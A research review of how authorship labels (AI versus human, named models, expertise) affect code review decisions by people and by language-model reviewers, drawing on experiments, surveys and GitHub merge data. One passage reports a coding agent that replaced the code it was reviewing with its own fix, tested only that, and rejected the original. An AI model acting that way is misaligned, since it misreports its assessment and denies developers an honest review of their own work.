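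A change in how people look at code is therefore poor evidence of a change in what they decide. However, Yabesi and colleagues' experiment could have missed a moderate effect on decisions. It had 222 decisions split evenly between two labels, with an acceptance rate near 50%. With that sample, the acceptance rates for the two labels would have had to differ by about 19 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

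### Better repairs by people who knew the source

Tang and colleagues provide the best evidence that knowing the source can improve results. Their 28 participants, mostly students, worked on three small Java projects: a path-finding puzzle, a calculator and a zoo management system. Copilot had written parts of each, from prompts the researchers chose because they led it to make representative mistakes. The projects contained 12 bugs in total. Participants had 20 minutes per project to check and repair the code, and could run it, edit it and ask Copilot for help.

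The researchers randomly chose 14 participants to tell about Copilot's role. Of the 14 they did not tell, three realised it anyway, which may have slightly reduced the difference between the groups.

| Measure | Informed group | Uninformed group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs repaired | 57.7% | 44.6% | 0.042 |
| Total fixation time per project | 254 s | 207 s | 0.050 |
| Self-rated effort | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.042 |
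| Uses of code search and navigation per project | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.078 |
| Uses of Copilot per project | 11.2 | 6.1 | 0.093 |

On average, informed participants repaired about 1.6 more of the 12 bugs. As a group, they did better on eight bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. They also looked at the material for about 23% longer. The differences in searching and Copilot use did not meet the usual 5% threshold for significance.

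This comparison avoids one problem with Khojah and colleagues' label. In Tang and colleagues' study, both groups could see the prompts as comments in the code, so the prompts alone can't explain why the informed group did better. But knowing that Copilot had written the code may have led participants to use those comments differently. The paper is unclear on this point, because it reports that the informed group had a higher ratio of time on code to time on comments, but concludes that this group paid more attention to the prompts.

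The informed group may also have done better because it used Copilot more. *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), the published version of the study, mentions that this group both performed better and relied more on Copilot. A participant who asks an LLM to rewrite a suspicious function can fix a bug without reading the original code carefully.

Alternatively, participants who knew the source may have had a better idea of what kinds of mistake to look for. Several thought that LLMs were good at syntax but poor at logic, and one said they would therefore concentrate on the logic of LLM-generated code. Copilot made such a mistake in one project, where its constructor for a lion tried to set the colour of its feathers. If participants used the label this way, it would have helped by directing their attention to the right places, and total reading time would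 matter less.

With 14 people in each group, a few unusually strong programmers could account for much of the difference. The paper also doesn't make clear whether its test of the repair rates treated each person as one observation. If it counted several attempts by the same person as independent, the p-value of 0.042, already close to the threshold, is probably too low.

Even if the improvement is real, repairing code is a different task from deciding whether to merge it. Participants could run the programs and had much more time per fault than most reviewers have. Every part they had to check contained a bug, so the experiment couldn't show whether the informed group would also have been more suspicious of correct code.

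### Does longer reading catch more bugs?

Smith, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs*, asked 21 programmers to find faults in how three large programs used memory. Programmers who found a bug typically returned to the faulty line or spent longer on it. Those who missed it had often looked at the same line without recognising the problem.

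However, a programmer who notices something odd will look at it again, so the longer look may be a result of finding the bug. Making someone else look at the line for longer might not help. Khojah and colleagues cite work by Chandrika and colleagues that linked longer fixations on buggy code to finding more bugs, but this was also a correlation.

Smith and colleagues also found that successful programmers made shorter jumps between fixations and went back over code more often. This gives some support to Khojah and colleagues' view that short saccades indicate careful reading. If the pattern holds for code review in general, the unchanged saccade length in their experiment is a reason to doubt that the LLM label made reviewers much better at finding faults. But the programmers in Smith and colleagues' experiment were searching for a problem described in a bug report, whereas a reviewer usually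 doesn't know whether there is a bug.

Records from real projects have a similar limitation. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) found that reviewers of Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, were more likely to identify a security vulnerability when the review took longer. The extra time may have helped reviewers find the vulnerability, but finding one could also have made the review longer, because the code's author and the reviewer then had to discuss it.

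Tang and colleagues chose at random whom to tell about the code's source, which avoids this problem for the effect of knowing the source but not for the effect of reading time. Informed participants read for longer and repaired more bugs, but they may also have used Copilot more and looked for different mistakes, and any of these could have produced the extra repairs. If an AI label did make reviewers catch more bugs, they should also accept fewer incorrect changes, but Singh and colleagues found no statistically supported evidence of this in their much larger experiment. To find out whether reading time itself matters, researchers would have to vary it directly, for example by making a random half of reviewers spend longer on the same code.

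## Do language models acting as reviewers merge differently when the label changes?

Some do. In an experiment with three language models, changing only the name of the code's supposed author changed how likely they were to merge it, in one case by almost 20 percentage points. The direction of the change depended on the reviewing model and the language of its instructions. However, every label named an AI system or nobody in particular. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a language model is less likely to merge the same code under an AI label than under a human one.

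AI systems already review a lot of AI-written code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 agent-written pull requests with AI reviews on GitHub between January 2024 and April 2026, or 8.8% of the agent-written pull requests they could identify. The number reviewed by a product from a different company or team than the coding agent's rose from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to 25,492 in the third. The review tool CodeRabbit suggested refactoring more often on pull requests from Claude Code than on those from Copilot (35.0% against 10.5%), but differences in the two agents' code may explain this.

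A label can give a reviewing model information about authorship that it would struggle to work out from the code. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested whether models could recognise programs they had written. After correction for how readily each model claimed authorship, accuracy was between 49% and 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The MERGE/TEST experiment

In 2026 a researcher tested whether language models judge code by the reputation of the model that supposedly wrote it. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 100 Python snippets of 26 to 45 lines, each in a clean version and a buggy version that were identical except for a deliberately added bug. The clean versions passed automated tests and the buggy ones failed them. The researcher checked ten pairs by hand, and an agent running Claude Fable 5.1 agreed on all ten and screened 53 more. The results come from these 63 pairs.

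One snippet discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. The clean version sorts the values as numbers, but the buggy version sorts them as text, which puts 10 before 9, so it can discard the wrong values.

The reviewers were Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, all open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The researcher switched off their reasoning mode, so the models answered without first working through the code in writing. For each snippet, they had to choose MERGE or TEST.

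Only the "submitted_by" line, which gave the supposed author, differed between the labels. The researcher used the names of models from 12 families, including the reviewer's own, along with three meaningless placebo names and the phrase "an external assistant". Another condition omitted the line. When asked afterwards who had submitted the code, the reviewers answered correctly 99.8% of the time, so the results can't be due to reviewers missing the label.

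A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The researcher took the probabilities of the two permitted answers and calculated

$$P(\text{MERGE}) = \frac{p(\text{MERGE})}{p(\text{MERGE}) + p(\text{TEST})}.$$

If a model gives MERGE a probability of 0.06 and TEST a probability of 0.54, then P(MERGE) is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.54) = 0.10. This measure detects small changes that a count of decisions would miss, but some of them may not matter in practice. If a label raises P(MERGE) from 0.10 to 0.30, a system that always takes the likelier answer would still send the code for testing, while one that picks its answer at random, in proportion to the probabilities, would merge three times as often.

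### When merging pays

The instructions stated what each choice would cost. Testing a snippet takes 3 minutes, and merging a bug costs 120. If $q$ is the chance that a snippet has a bug, merging it has an expected cost of $120q$ minutes, so merging pays only if

$$120q < 3, \quad \text{or} \quad q < \frac{1}{40}.$$

A reviewer should therefore merge only when it is more than 97.5% sure the code is clean. The main results use this pair of costs, though the researcher also tried four others.

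Without a label, and with instructions in English, Qwen's P(MERGE) averaged 0.16 for clean snippets and 0.09 for buggy ones. If Qwen merged at these rates, the expected cost of a buggy snippet would be

$$0.09 \times 120 + 0.91 \times 3 \approx 13.5 \text{ minutes},$$

against 3 minutes for testing it every time. On a clean snippet, Qwen would save only about half a minute on average by sometimes skipping the test. It would do better than a rule of always testing only if fewer than about 4% of snippets had bugs, and in this experiment half of them did.

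The researcher then translated the instructions into Polish and Chinese, but left the code, the label line and the two possible answers unchanged.

| Language of instructions | P(MERGE), clean | P(MERGE), buggy | Expected cost of a buggy snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.09 | 13.5 minutes |
| Polish | 0.34 | 0.22 | 28.7 minutes |
| Chinese | 0.51 | 0.34 | 42.8 minutes |

Qwen was nearly four times as likely to merge a buggy snippet in Chinese as in English, although the stated costs were the same. The translation mainly changed Qwen's threshold for merging and hardly affected its ability to tell clean code from buggy code. If these averages are treated as merge rates, $d'$, a measure of that ability, is about 0.35 in English, 0.36 in Polish and 0.44 in Chinese, all low.

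### What the names did

For each label, the researcher compared P(MERGE) with and without the label on the same snippet, then averaged the differences over all 63 pairs. The table shows the results for Qwen.

| Label | English | Polish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo name | +0.077 | −0.021 | −0.031 |
| Models that Qwen recognised | +0.100 | −0.010 | +0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.189 | +0.031 | +0.080 |

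In English, Qwen's unlabelled P(MERGE) averaged 0.125 over clean and buggy code, and the Claude Opus 4.6 label raised it to about 0.31. But a meaningless name also raised it, by about three-quarters as much as the name of a model that Qwen recognised. Without the placebo labels, the researcher might have attributed the whole 0.100 to the models' reputations.

In Polish and Chinese, placebo names lowered P(MERGE) instead. P(MERGE) was still higher with the name Claude Opus 4.6 than with a placebo name, by about 0.11 in English, 0.05 in Polish and 0.11 in Chinese. Qwen's response to that name was therefore more consistent across languages than its response to the presence of a name.

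The 95% interval for the Claude Opus 4.6 effect in English is narrow, from 0.171 to 0.208, but it covers only the uncertainty from the choice of these 63 pairs. The translations show that changing the prompt can matter far more than the choice of pairs.

Names from all 12 model families lowered gpt-oss's P(MERGE). Of the families, OpenAI, which developed gpt-oss, had the smallest effect and Gemma the largest, with Gemma names flipping 34 of 126 decisions (27%) from MERGE to TEST. The label that lowered P(MERGE) the most was "an external assistant", by 0.20, even though it names no model and so has no track record.

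The models did not rank the names similarly. The researcher had suspected that models pick up opinions about each other from online discussion in their training data, and if they had all absorbed the same opinions, their rankings should have been similar. With English instructions and the main costs, the rank correlation between Qwen's and gpt-oss's orderings was −0.25, though they shared only seven labels and the interval runs from −0.71 to 0.14. Each model's own ordering was fairly stable, with correlations between one half of the snippets and the other of 0.96 for Qwen, 0.72 for Gemma and 0.68 for gpt-oss.

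A stable ordering doesn't necessarily reflect reputation. In a separate check of name recognition, gpt-oss recognised only one open-weight model. All Gemma models are open-weight, so it recognised at most one of the Gemma names it penalised so heavily. It may have been responding to an unfamiliar word, or to an association with the name unrelated to code.

The models did not consistently favour their own makers either. When Qwen was the reviewer and its instructions were in English, every Claude name did better than every Qwen name, and models from Alibaba, which makes Qwen, came last of all the families. The reviewers also did not consistently favour models from their own country. Qwen, a Chinese model, slightly favoured American names when its instructions were in English and Chinese names when they were in Chinese.

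### Do the labels let more bugs through?

The published label effects average the clean and buggy versions of the code, so the effect on each version can't be determined from them. The Claude Opus 4.6 label raised Qwen's average P(MERGE) by 0.189 in English, but the change could have been very different for clean and buggy code.

| Where the rise occurs | Clean code merged | Buggy code merged | Expected cost of a buggy snippet |
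|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 0.16 | 0.09 | 13.5 minutes |
| Only on clean code | 0.54 | 0.09 | 13.5 minutes |
| Equally on both | 0.35 | 0.28 | 35.6 minutes |
| Only on buggy code | 0.16 | 0.47 | 57.8 minutes |

In the second row, the label would make Qwen a much better reviewer. In the last row, Qwen would merge buggy code more often than clean code. The researcher published the code and the snippets, so anyone could rerun the experiment and report the results for the two versions separately.

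The same gap makes it hard to say whether gpt-oss's distrust of Gemma names did any harm. Moving a clean snippet from MERGE to TEST wastes 3 minutes, while moving a buggy one saves 117. If even one of the 34 flipped decisions involved a buggy snippet, the distrust saved time overall. Distrust based only on a name can look useful in this experiment because half the code has bugs and testing takes little time.

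The labels also can't show how a model reviewer would respond to human authorship, because "an external assistant" could equally suggest a person or another AI. Even a large difference between the Claude and Gemma names would not show whether the model merges code under either name more or less often than code under a colleague's name.

### Labels that describe the author's skill

The best evidence on correct and faulty code separately comes from *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), though the study varied the author's apparent expertise, not whether the author was human. For each of five programming languages, the researchers took 200 problems from a programming contest, each with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution. They replaced all the comments in the code with one suggesting that the author was an expert or a novice, such as "I'm new to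 coding". Six language models then judged whether each solution was correct.

That is a judgement of correctness, and a reviewer could have other reasons not to merge correct code. But it shows how often a model would pass a faulty program. The table gives the Python results for four of the models, with discrimination scores calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Correct code passed, no comment → novice | Incorrect code passed, no comment → novice | d', no comment → novice |
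|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% → 79.6% | 36.9% → 29.0% | 1.36 → 1.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% → 76.0% | 36.5% → 32.2% | 1.18 → 1.17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% → 53.2% | 19.3% → 13.2% | 1.23 → 1.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% → 49.5% | 16.5% → 15.1% | 0.95 → 1.02 |

The first three models became stricter with both correct and incorrect code, and their ability to tell the two apart hardly changed. This is what we would expect from distrust. Llama's verdicts barely changed. Across all the models and languages, the novice comment pushed verdicts towards "incorrect" in 95% of cases, by an average of 5.6 percentage points.

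In a project where 50 of every 1,000 changes have a bug, GPT-4o at these rates would stop about four more bugs under the novice label and reject about 48 more correct changes. If models treat an AI label like a novice label, it would make them reject many more correct changes to catch a few more bugs, but nobody has shown that they treat the two alike.

Calling the author an expert had a smaller and less consistent effect. GPT-4o passed 39.2% of the incorrect Python programs with the expert comment, compared with 36.9% without it, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed slightly fewer. The two-word comment "Correct code", which describes the code rather than its author, had a much larger effect. It raised the share of incorrect Python programs that Llama passed from 16.5% to 41.9%, and the share of correct ones from 49.0% to 83.3%.

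Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict on the Python programs. This instruction reduced the effect of the novice comment to less than one percentage point for either kind of code, but it also lowered Gemini's overall accuracy without any added comment from 71.6% to about 66.8%. Gemini had to predict the results of its tests because the task gave it only the problem and the program.

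### Naming an AI author in a choice between two programs

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, varied which AI had supposedly written the code. They gave models 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks, each with one right and one wrong answer, and asked them to choose the better one. In one condition, a note attributed the first answer to "the well-known model 'AlphaCode2'" and the second to an anonymised system. They showed each pair in both orders, so the right answer was attributed to AlphaCode2 half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

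The table shows how often two small Qwen models chose the right answer, without the note and with it.

| Model and task | Note favours right answer | Note favours wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, writing code | 61.0% → 66.1% | 44.3% → 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, repairing code | 67.4% → 72.5% | 49.3% → 42.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, writing code | 67.5% → 70.0% | 75.4% → 75.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, repairing code | 74.4% → 77.8% | 79.8% → 78.7% |

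Labelling an answer with the well-known name made Qwen2.5-Coder-3B choose it 5 to 7 percentage points more often, whether the answer was right or wrong. The effect on Qwen3-4B was smaller, and its figures are harder to trust because Zhao and colleagues report that a general-purpose Qwen model gave a usable answer only about 44% of the time. If the note changed which questions the model answered, the two percentages in each cell may describe different sets of pairs.

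The note didn't always work in the named model's favour. In a third task, the models had to pick the correct unit test from a pair. When the note favoured the right test, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 58.4% to 43.5%, and a GPT model's fell from 77.5% to 62.5%. The same GPT model had become slightly more accurate on writing and repairing code. The experiment doesn't show why the note's effect differed between tasks.

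Another note, which attributed one answer to the judging model's own family, had little effect on which program the model chose. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in either order, and for the GPT model by less than one. This is another reason to doubt that models generally favour code labelled as their own family's.

The order of the answers mattered more than the famous name. Without any note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the right program 61.0% of the time when it came first and 44.3% when it came second. A note saying the first answer was a refined version of the second changed these figures to 86.9% and 16.8%. As with the comment "Correct code", a claim bearing directly on quality had a much larger effect than a name.

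A name probably influences a forced choice more than it would influence a merge decision, as with the students who chose between two patches.

### Human and AI labels on other kinds of work

In experiments that directly compare human and AI labels on prose, language models usually favour the human label. In *The human-authorship halo*, the experiment on literary style described earlier, labels shifted people's choices towards writing labelled as human by 13.7 percentage points and AI judges' choices by 34.3 points. The comparison was uneven because the labels credited GPT-4 and the celebrated French writer Raymond Queneau, but the AI judges showed a bias of similar size when the labels read only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

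In *The Silent Judge* (2025), models judging written answers favoured those credited to an expert, then a human, then an LLM, then an unknown source. Swapping the human and LLM labels shifted verdicts towards the human-labelled answer by 4 percentage points in one comparison and 16 in another. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports the same ranking and some identical figures, so it adds little independent evidence. In both papers, the judges rarely mentioned the label when explaining their verdicts. If models reviewing code behave the same way, a maintainer can't rule out a label effect by reading their comments.

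There are two reasons to expect a smaller effect on code. In *The Silent Judge*, source labels mattered more for creative writing than for factual answers, and whether a program works is closer to a factual question. Labels also seem to matter more when the evidence is hard to assess. When the right answer carried the AlphaCode2 note, Qwen3-4B's accuracy at choosing repaired code rose by about 6 percentage points on hard problems but only 1 on easy ones. A human label might therefore influence a reviewer little when a bug is obvious and more when it is subtle.

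The wording of the label may also matter. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* cites earlier research in which human readers discounted AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing, and in which an "AI-generated" label counted against the writing mainly when readers took it to mean that AI had written everything. If model reviewers respond the same way, an experiment that used only the "AI-generated" label could overstate the penalty for code that a person wrote with AI help.

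Words such as "yours" and "another model's" can themselves change the scores a model gives. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to score sets of constraints for a story, which carried no trace of anyone's writing style. Without labels, the models did not favour their own selections. They gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, even when the labels were false. Qwen3.6-27B did the opposite with code and placed its own family last, but those labels were product names, which it may not have connected with itself.

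*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that most of the models it tested expressed more trust in human experts but tended to choose the algorithm when they had to rely on one or the other. Only two models favoured the same side in both tests. So a model that rates human-labelled code more highly might still merge AI-labelled code just as often.

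*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* compared how people reviewed code labelled as human-written or AI-generated, using revisions known to be correct or incorrect. There appears to be no equivalent study of language models, even though they are far cheaper to test.

### How newer reviewers handle faulty code

The reviewers in the MERGE/TEST experiment answered immediately and could not run the code. Newer AI reviewers can often read the whole project and write their own tests, but they still accept many faulty changes. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The models reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model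 does before it answers.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Some of these acceptances may be defensible, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. The wrong patches were also unusually hard to judge, because Shen and colleagues chose ones that passed the ordinary tests. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected correct patches in only 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%.

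Another reviewer made the opposite kind of mistake on short programs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent rejected 26 of 143 correct programs (18%) but accepted none of 157 buggy ones. The agent could run code, but in 168 of the 171 reviews where it issued commands, it first replaced the program with its own fix, ran only that, and then rejected the original.

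Neither experiment varied an authorship label, and Shen and colleagues presented each patch as an anonymous commit. A label could substantially raise or lower over-compliance on their wrong patches. On the short programs, the coding agent's over-compliance was already zero, so a label that made it stricter could only lead it to reject more correct code.

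## Do reviewers' own accounts and real merge records agree with the experiments?

Reviewers' accounts and merge records agree only partly with the experiments. Most reviewers say they trust AI-written pull requests less and want more evidence before approving them, but researchers who tested merge decisions found either a small label effect or none they could detect. On GitHub, projects merge AI-written pull requests less often than human ones in some comparisons and more often in others. These findings can all be correct, because AI pull requests typically differ from human ones in much more than their label.

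### What reviewers say they do

In October 2026, Rahman and colleagues published two papers in which practitioners answered matched questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. *Plausible Is Not Enough* covers trust and evidence, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* covers willingness to accept a change. Both papers describe 239 respondents from 31 countries, with identical figures for nationality and experience. They appear to report the same survey, so they don't independently confirm each other.

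Most respondents had direct experience, as 78.2% had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. These are some of their answers from *Plausible Is Not Enough*:

| Answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly after reasoning through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
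| If in doubt, approve and document the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| If in doubt, ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| If in doubt, block the change | 19.4% | 43.9% |

The last three rows concern part of a change that is probably not wrong but can't be verified by the reviewer in the time available. In a direct comparison, 61.1% of respondents said they required more evidence for AI-authored changes, 27.6% said about the same and 11.3% said less.

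On initial trust, 64.9% rated the AI version lower, 24.3% rated both the same and 10.9% rated the AI version higher. The researchers expressed the size of this difference as a matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation. To calculate it, they ranked the differences between each person's two ratings by size and added up the ranks in each direction:

$$r = \frac{R_{\text{AI higher}} - R_{\text{AI lower}}}{R_{\text{AI higher}} + R_{\text{AI lower}}}.$$

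The result was −0.77, with a 95% interval from −0.86 to −0.68. A value of −1 would mean that everyone who gave two different ratings trusted the AI version less. The formula leaves out people who gave the same rating twice, so the result can be far from zero even when most people see no difference.

Respondents were stricter about AI-authored changes in only some respects. About half gave the same main reason for approving a change whether a human or an AI wrote it, and they reported using about three methods to check difficult logic in either case. Similar shares would pause a review over missing or weak tests, 47.7% for a human-authored change and 46.9% for an AI-authored one. But 29.3% would pause over unclear ownership of an AI-authored change, twice the 14.6% who would do so for a human-authored one.

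In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, respondents rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to accept a change without asking for further explanation if it had passed automated tests. The first two columns of figures give the share who answered "likely" or "very likely". The last two compare each person's ratings.

| Kind of change | Likely to accept, human | Likely to accept, AI | Rated AI lower | Rated AI higher |
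|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clean-up | 86.2% | 73.6% | 96 | 24 |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% | 120 | 33 |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% | 81 | 39 |
| Refactor | 52.3% | 19.7% | 146 | 21 |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% | 129 | 23 |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% | 117 | 15 |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% | 41 | 11 |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% | 95 | 18 |

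All eight differences in ratings were statistically significant. The rank-biserial correlation was weakest for added tests (−0.42) and strongest for refactors (−0.84). For security-sensitive code it was −0.56, although 78.2% of respondents gave both versions the same rating.

People can rate AI-generated code lower and still make the same decision about it. For code that runs several tasks at once, 117 people rated the AI version lower, but the share likely to accept it was less than one percentage point below the share for the human version. Most respondents were already unlikely to accept the human version without an explanation, so they could only be more reluctant to accept the AI version.

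The survey's 33-point gap for refactors is hard to reconcile with Singh and colleagues' experiment, in which 385 people accepted or rejected real revisions. The researchers would almost certainly have detected a drop in acceptance that large. The survey's average gap across the eight kinds of change is about 13 points, close to the smallest overall effect they could reliably detect, so the label could still have a smaller effect. The survey and the experiment also measured different outcomes, since a respondent who wants an explanation before accepting a change has not rejected it.

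### Why the answers may overstate the label effect

Respondents saw the human and AI versions of the question side by side, always with the human version first. This invited them to read the AI question as asking how their answer would change, a comparison that reviewers judging a single pull request aren't prompted to make.

The survey's purpose was also obvious. It was described as a comparison of human and AI authorship, and respondents were asked what made AI-authored changes harder to approve. Many said they saw no difference, but those who guessed what the researchers expected may have exaggerated one.

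Most importantly, nobody judged any code. In the earlier simple model, this makes the weight $w$ on reading the code 0, so the answer depends entirely on expectations about the author. If $w$ were 0.8, only a fifth of the difference in expectations would remain in the answer.

Respondents may also have pictured different code for the two authors. Asked what would make them postpone or skip an AI-authored pull request, 64.9% chose a vague or generic AI-written description and 51.0% chose a very large change that the author had not broken down. Respondents who imagine a large, poorly explained change when they read "AI-authored" may describe their real behaviour accurately, but their answers then reflect the change's size and description as well as the label. An experimenter would keep the size and description the same.

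Self-reports can also understate an effect. Most of the participants Khojah and colleagues interviewed said the AI label had not changed how they reviewed, even though participants on average looked at labelled code for longer. The survey's design makes exaggeration more likely, but we can't tell from the design how large the exaggeration is.

### Merge rates on GitHub

Repository records avoid these problems because they contain real decisions about real code. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that projects in the AIDev collection merged 76.8% of 31,268 closed agent pull requests and 82.8% of 6,135 human ones.

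Merge rates differ widely between submitters, which that six-point gap doesn't show. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) added human pull requests from the same projects and period to AIDev. Projects merged only 55.3% of the pull requests that bot accounts opened. For pull requests that people opened, the paper compared merge rates by how much of the project's existing code the submitter had written.

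| Submitter | With an AI agent | Human only |
|---|---|---|
| Top half of existing code owners | 73.2% | 89.7% |
| Lower half of existing code owners | 73.3% | 86.0% |
| No existing code in the project | 84.8% | 78.4% |
| All | 81.1% | 82.7% |

Projects merged the top code owners' AI-assisted work 16.5 percentage points less often than their other work, but for people with no code in the project, they merged AI-assisted work 6.4 points more often. A general dislike of AI can't explain both results. Gao and colleagues suspect that people use agents for easier tasks, but they did not test this.

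Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, also found that the submitter mattered. Among 64 features of 40,214 AIDev pull requests, the submitter's characteristics were the most strongly related to whether projects merged them, for both human and agent work.

Whether agent code is merged also depends on the project. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 attempts by agents to make software faster. The merge rate was 33% in projects that had rarely merged other agent pull requests and 84% in projects that usually had. The researchers found little in the fixes themselves that distinguished merged from unmerged ones, apart from the share of deleted lines.

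A pull request can also fail for reasons unrelated to a reviewer's opinion of it. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected agent pull requests. In 35.7% they found a clear failure by the agent, such as code that did not pass its tests. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Distrust of the label could account for some of the unexplained rejections, but the records can't show how many.

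### How merge rates can differ when the label has no effect

Even the direction of the gap can depend on which pull requests are compared. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied 349,156 pull requests that change server and network configuration. They separated pull requests openly attributed to agents from those that came mostly from developers' own accounts but had traces of an agent in their commits.

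Projects merged 87.4% of the pull requests in this second group, compared with 78.9% of human ones. But within the same project, and after adjustment for size, pull requests in this group were merged 4.0 percentage points less often than human ones. Developers tended to use agents in projects with high merge rates. Those projects also merged 86.2% of human pull requests, compared with 75.6% in other projects.

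A similar reversal can occur when reviewers ignore the label completely. In this invented example, the chance of merging depends only on the project and the size of the change:

| Project and change | Merge rate under either label | AI-labelled, merged | Human-labelled, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive project, small change | 95% | 190 of 200 | 152 of 160 |
| Permissive project, large change | 85% | 510 of 600 | 34 of 40 |
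| Strict project, small change | 75% | 30 of 40 | 450 of 600 |
| Strict project, large change | 55% | 88 of 160 | 110 of 200 |
| All | | 818 of 1,000 (81.8%) | 746 of 1,000 (74.6%) |

Overall, AI-labelled changes are merged 7.2 points more often, but within each project they are merged less often, by 5.5 points in the permissive one (87.5% against 93%) and 11 points in the strict one (59% against 70%). These differences come from project and size, not the label. AI-labelled changes come mostly from the permissive project, which raises their overall merge rate, but most of them are large, which lowers their rate within each project.

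Researchers can adjust for project and size because GitHub records both. Code quality and developer experience are much harder to adjust for, and Barrak and colleagues warn that these may differ even within one project. Comparing pull requests from the same developers helps account for experience. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which projects merged Claude Code pull requests less often than human ones from the same developers and projects. But a developer might give an agent the tasks they care least about, or check its code less carefully than their own.

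Comparing openly attributed agent work with agent work submitted under developers' names looks closer to a test of the label. Within projects, and after adjustment for the type of change, the merge rate for openly attributed work was 8.4 percentage points below that for human work, and the rate for work under developers' names was 2.1 points below. However, developers who submit an agent's code under their own names may have checked it first, and they can answer questions about it. Their commits also contain traces of the agent, such as co-author trailers, which are labels too, although reviewers may overlook them.

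The pattern also varied between tools. Projects merged 86.6% of Copilot's work when a developer submitted it and 70.3% when the agent opened the pull request, but for Claude the two rates were almost the same. Barrak and colleagues examined 60 rejected agent pull requests and found only four where the explanation explicitly concerned agent-generated work.

The "human" group usually contains some undisclosed AI code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, counted a pull request as human if it had no recognised sign of an agent or bot. Barrak and colleagues also searched the commits. After setting ordinary bots aside, they found traces of agents in 12.3% of the pull requests that would otherwise have been counted as human. Leaving these in the human group would raise its merge rate from 78.9% to about 79.9%, and widen its lead over openly attributed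 agent work from 2.6 to 3.6 points. Even with these removed, the group would still include any AI code that left no trace.

### Review effort and tone

Respondents to the October survey said they checked AI-authored changes more thoroughly, but many AI-assisted changes on GitHub received no visible review. Gao and colleagues found that 79.0% of merged AI-assisted pull requests had no feedback from anyone except the submitter or an AI bot, compared with 19.8% of merged human-only ones. When the submitter had no existing code in the project, AI-assisted changes were merged in about four hours on average, compared with 3.7 days for human-only ones.

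This does not show that reviewers trusted the AI label, because if the submitter also merged the change, no independent reviewer decided on it. In a separate collection of projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests, while the corresponding figure for human work was 21.5%. Agent pull requests get more independent review than human ones if researchers count that developer as an independent reviewer, but less if they count the developer as the author.

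Reviewing habits may also have changed. In the same data, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human-written pull requests' share of about 14% by early 2026. Studies of 2025 records may therefore describe an early period when developers checked agents' work unusually little before merging it.

Reviewers' comments show little hostility towards agent pull requests. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) ran an emotion classifier on review comments from 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects in the AIDev dataset for *More Code, Less Reuse*. Most comments on both agent and human pull requests were neutral. Comments on agent pull requests scored higher for neutrality, joy and sadness, while those on human ones scored higher for anger, disgust, fear and surprise.

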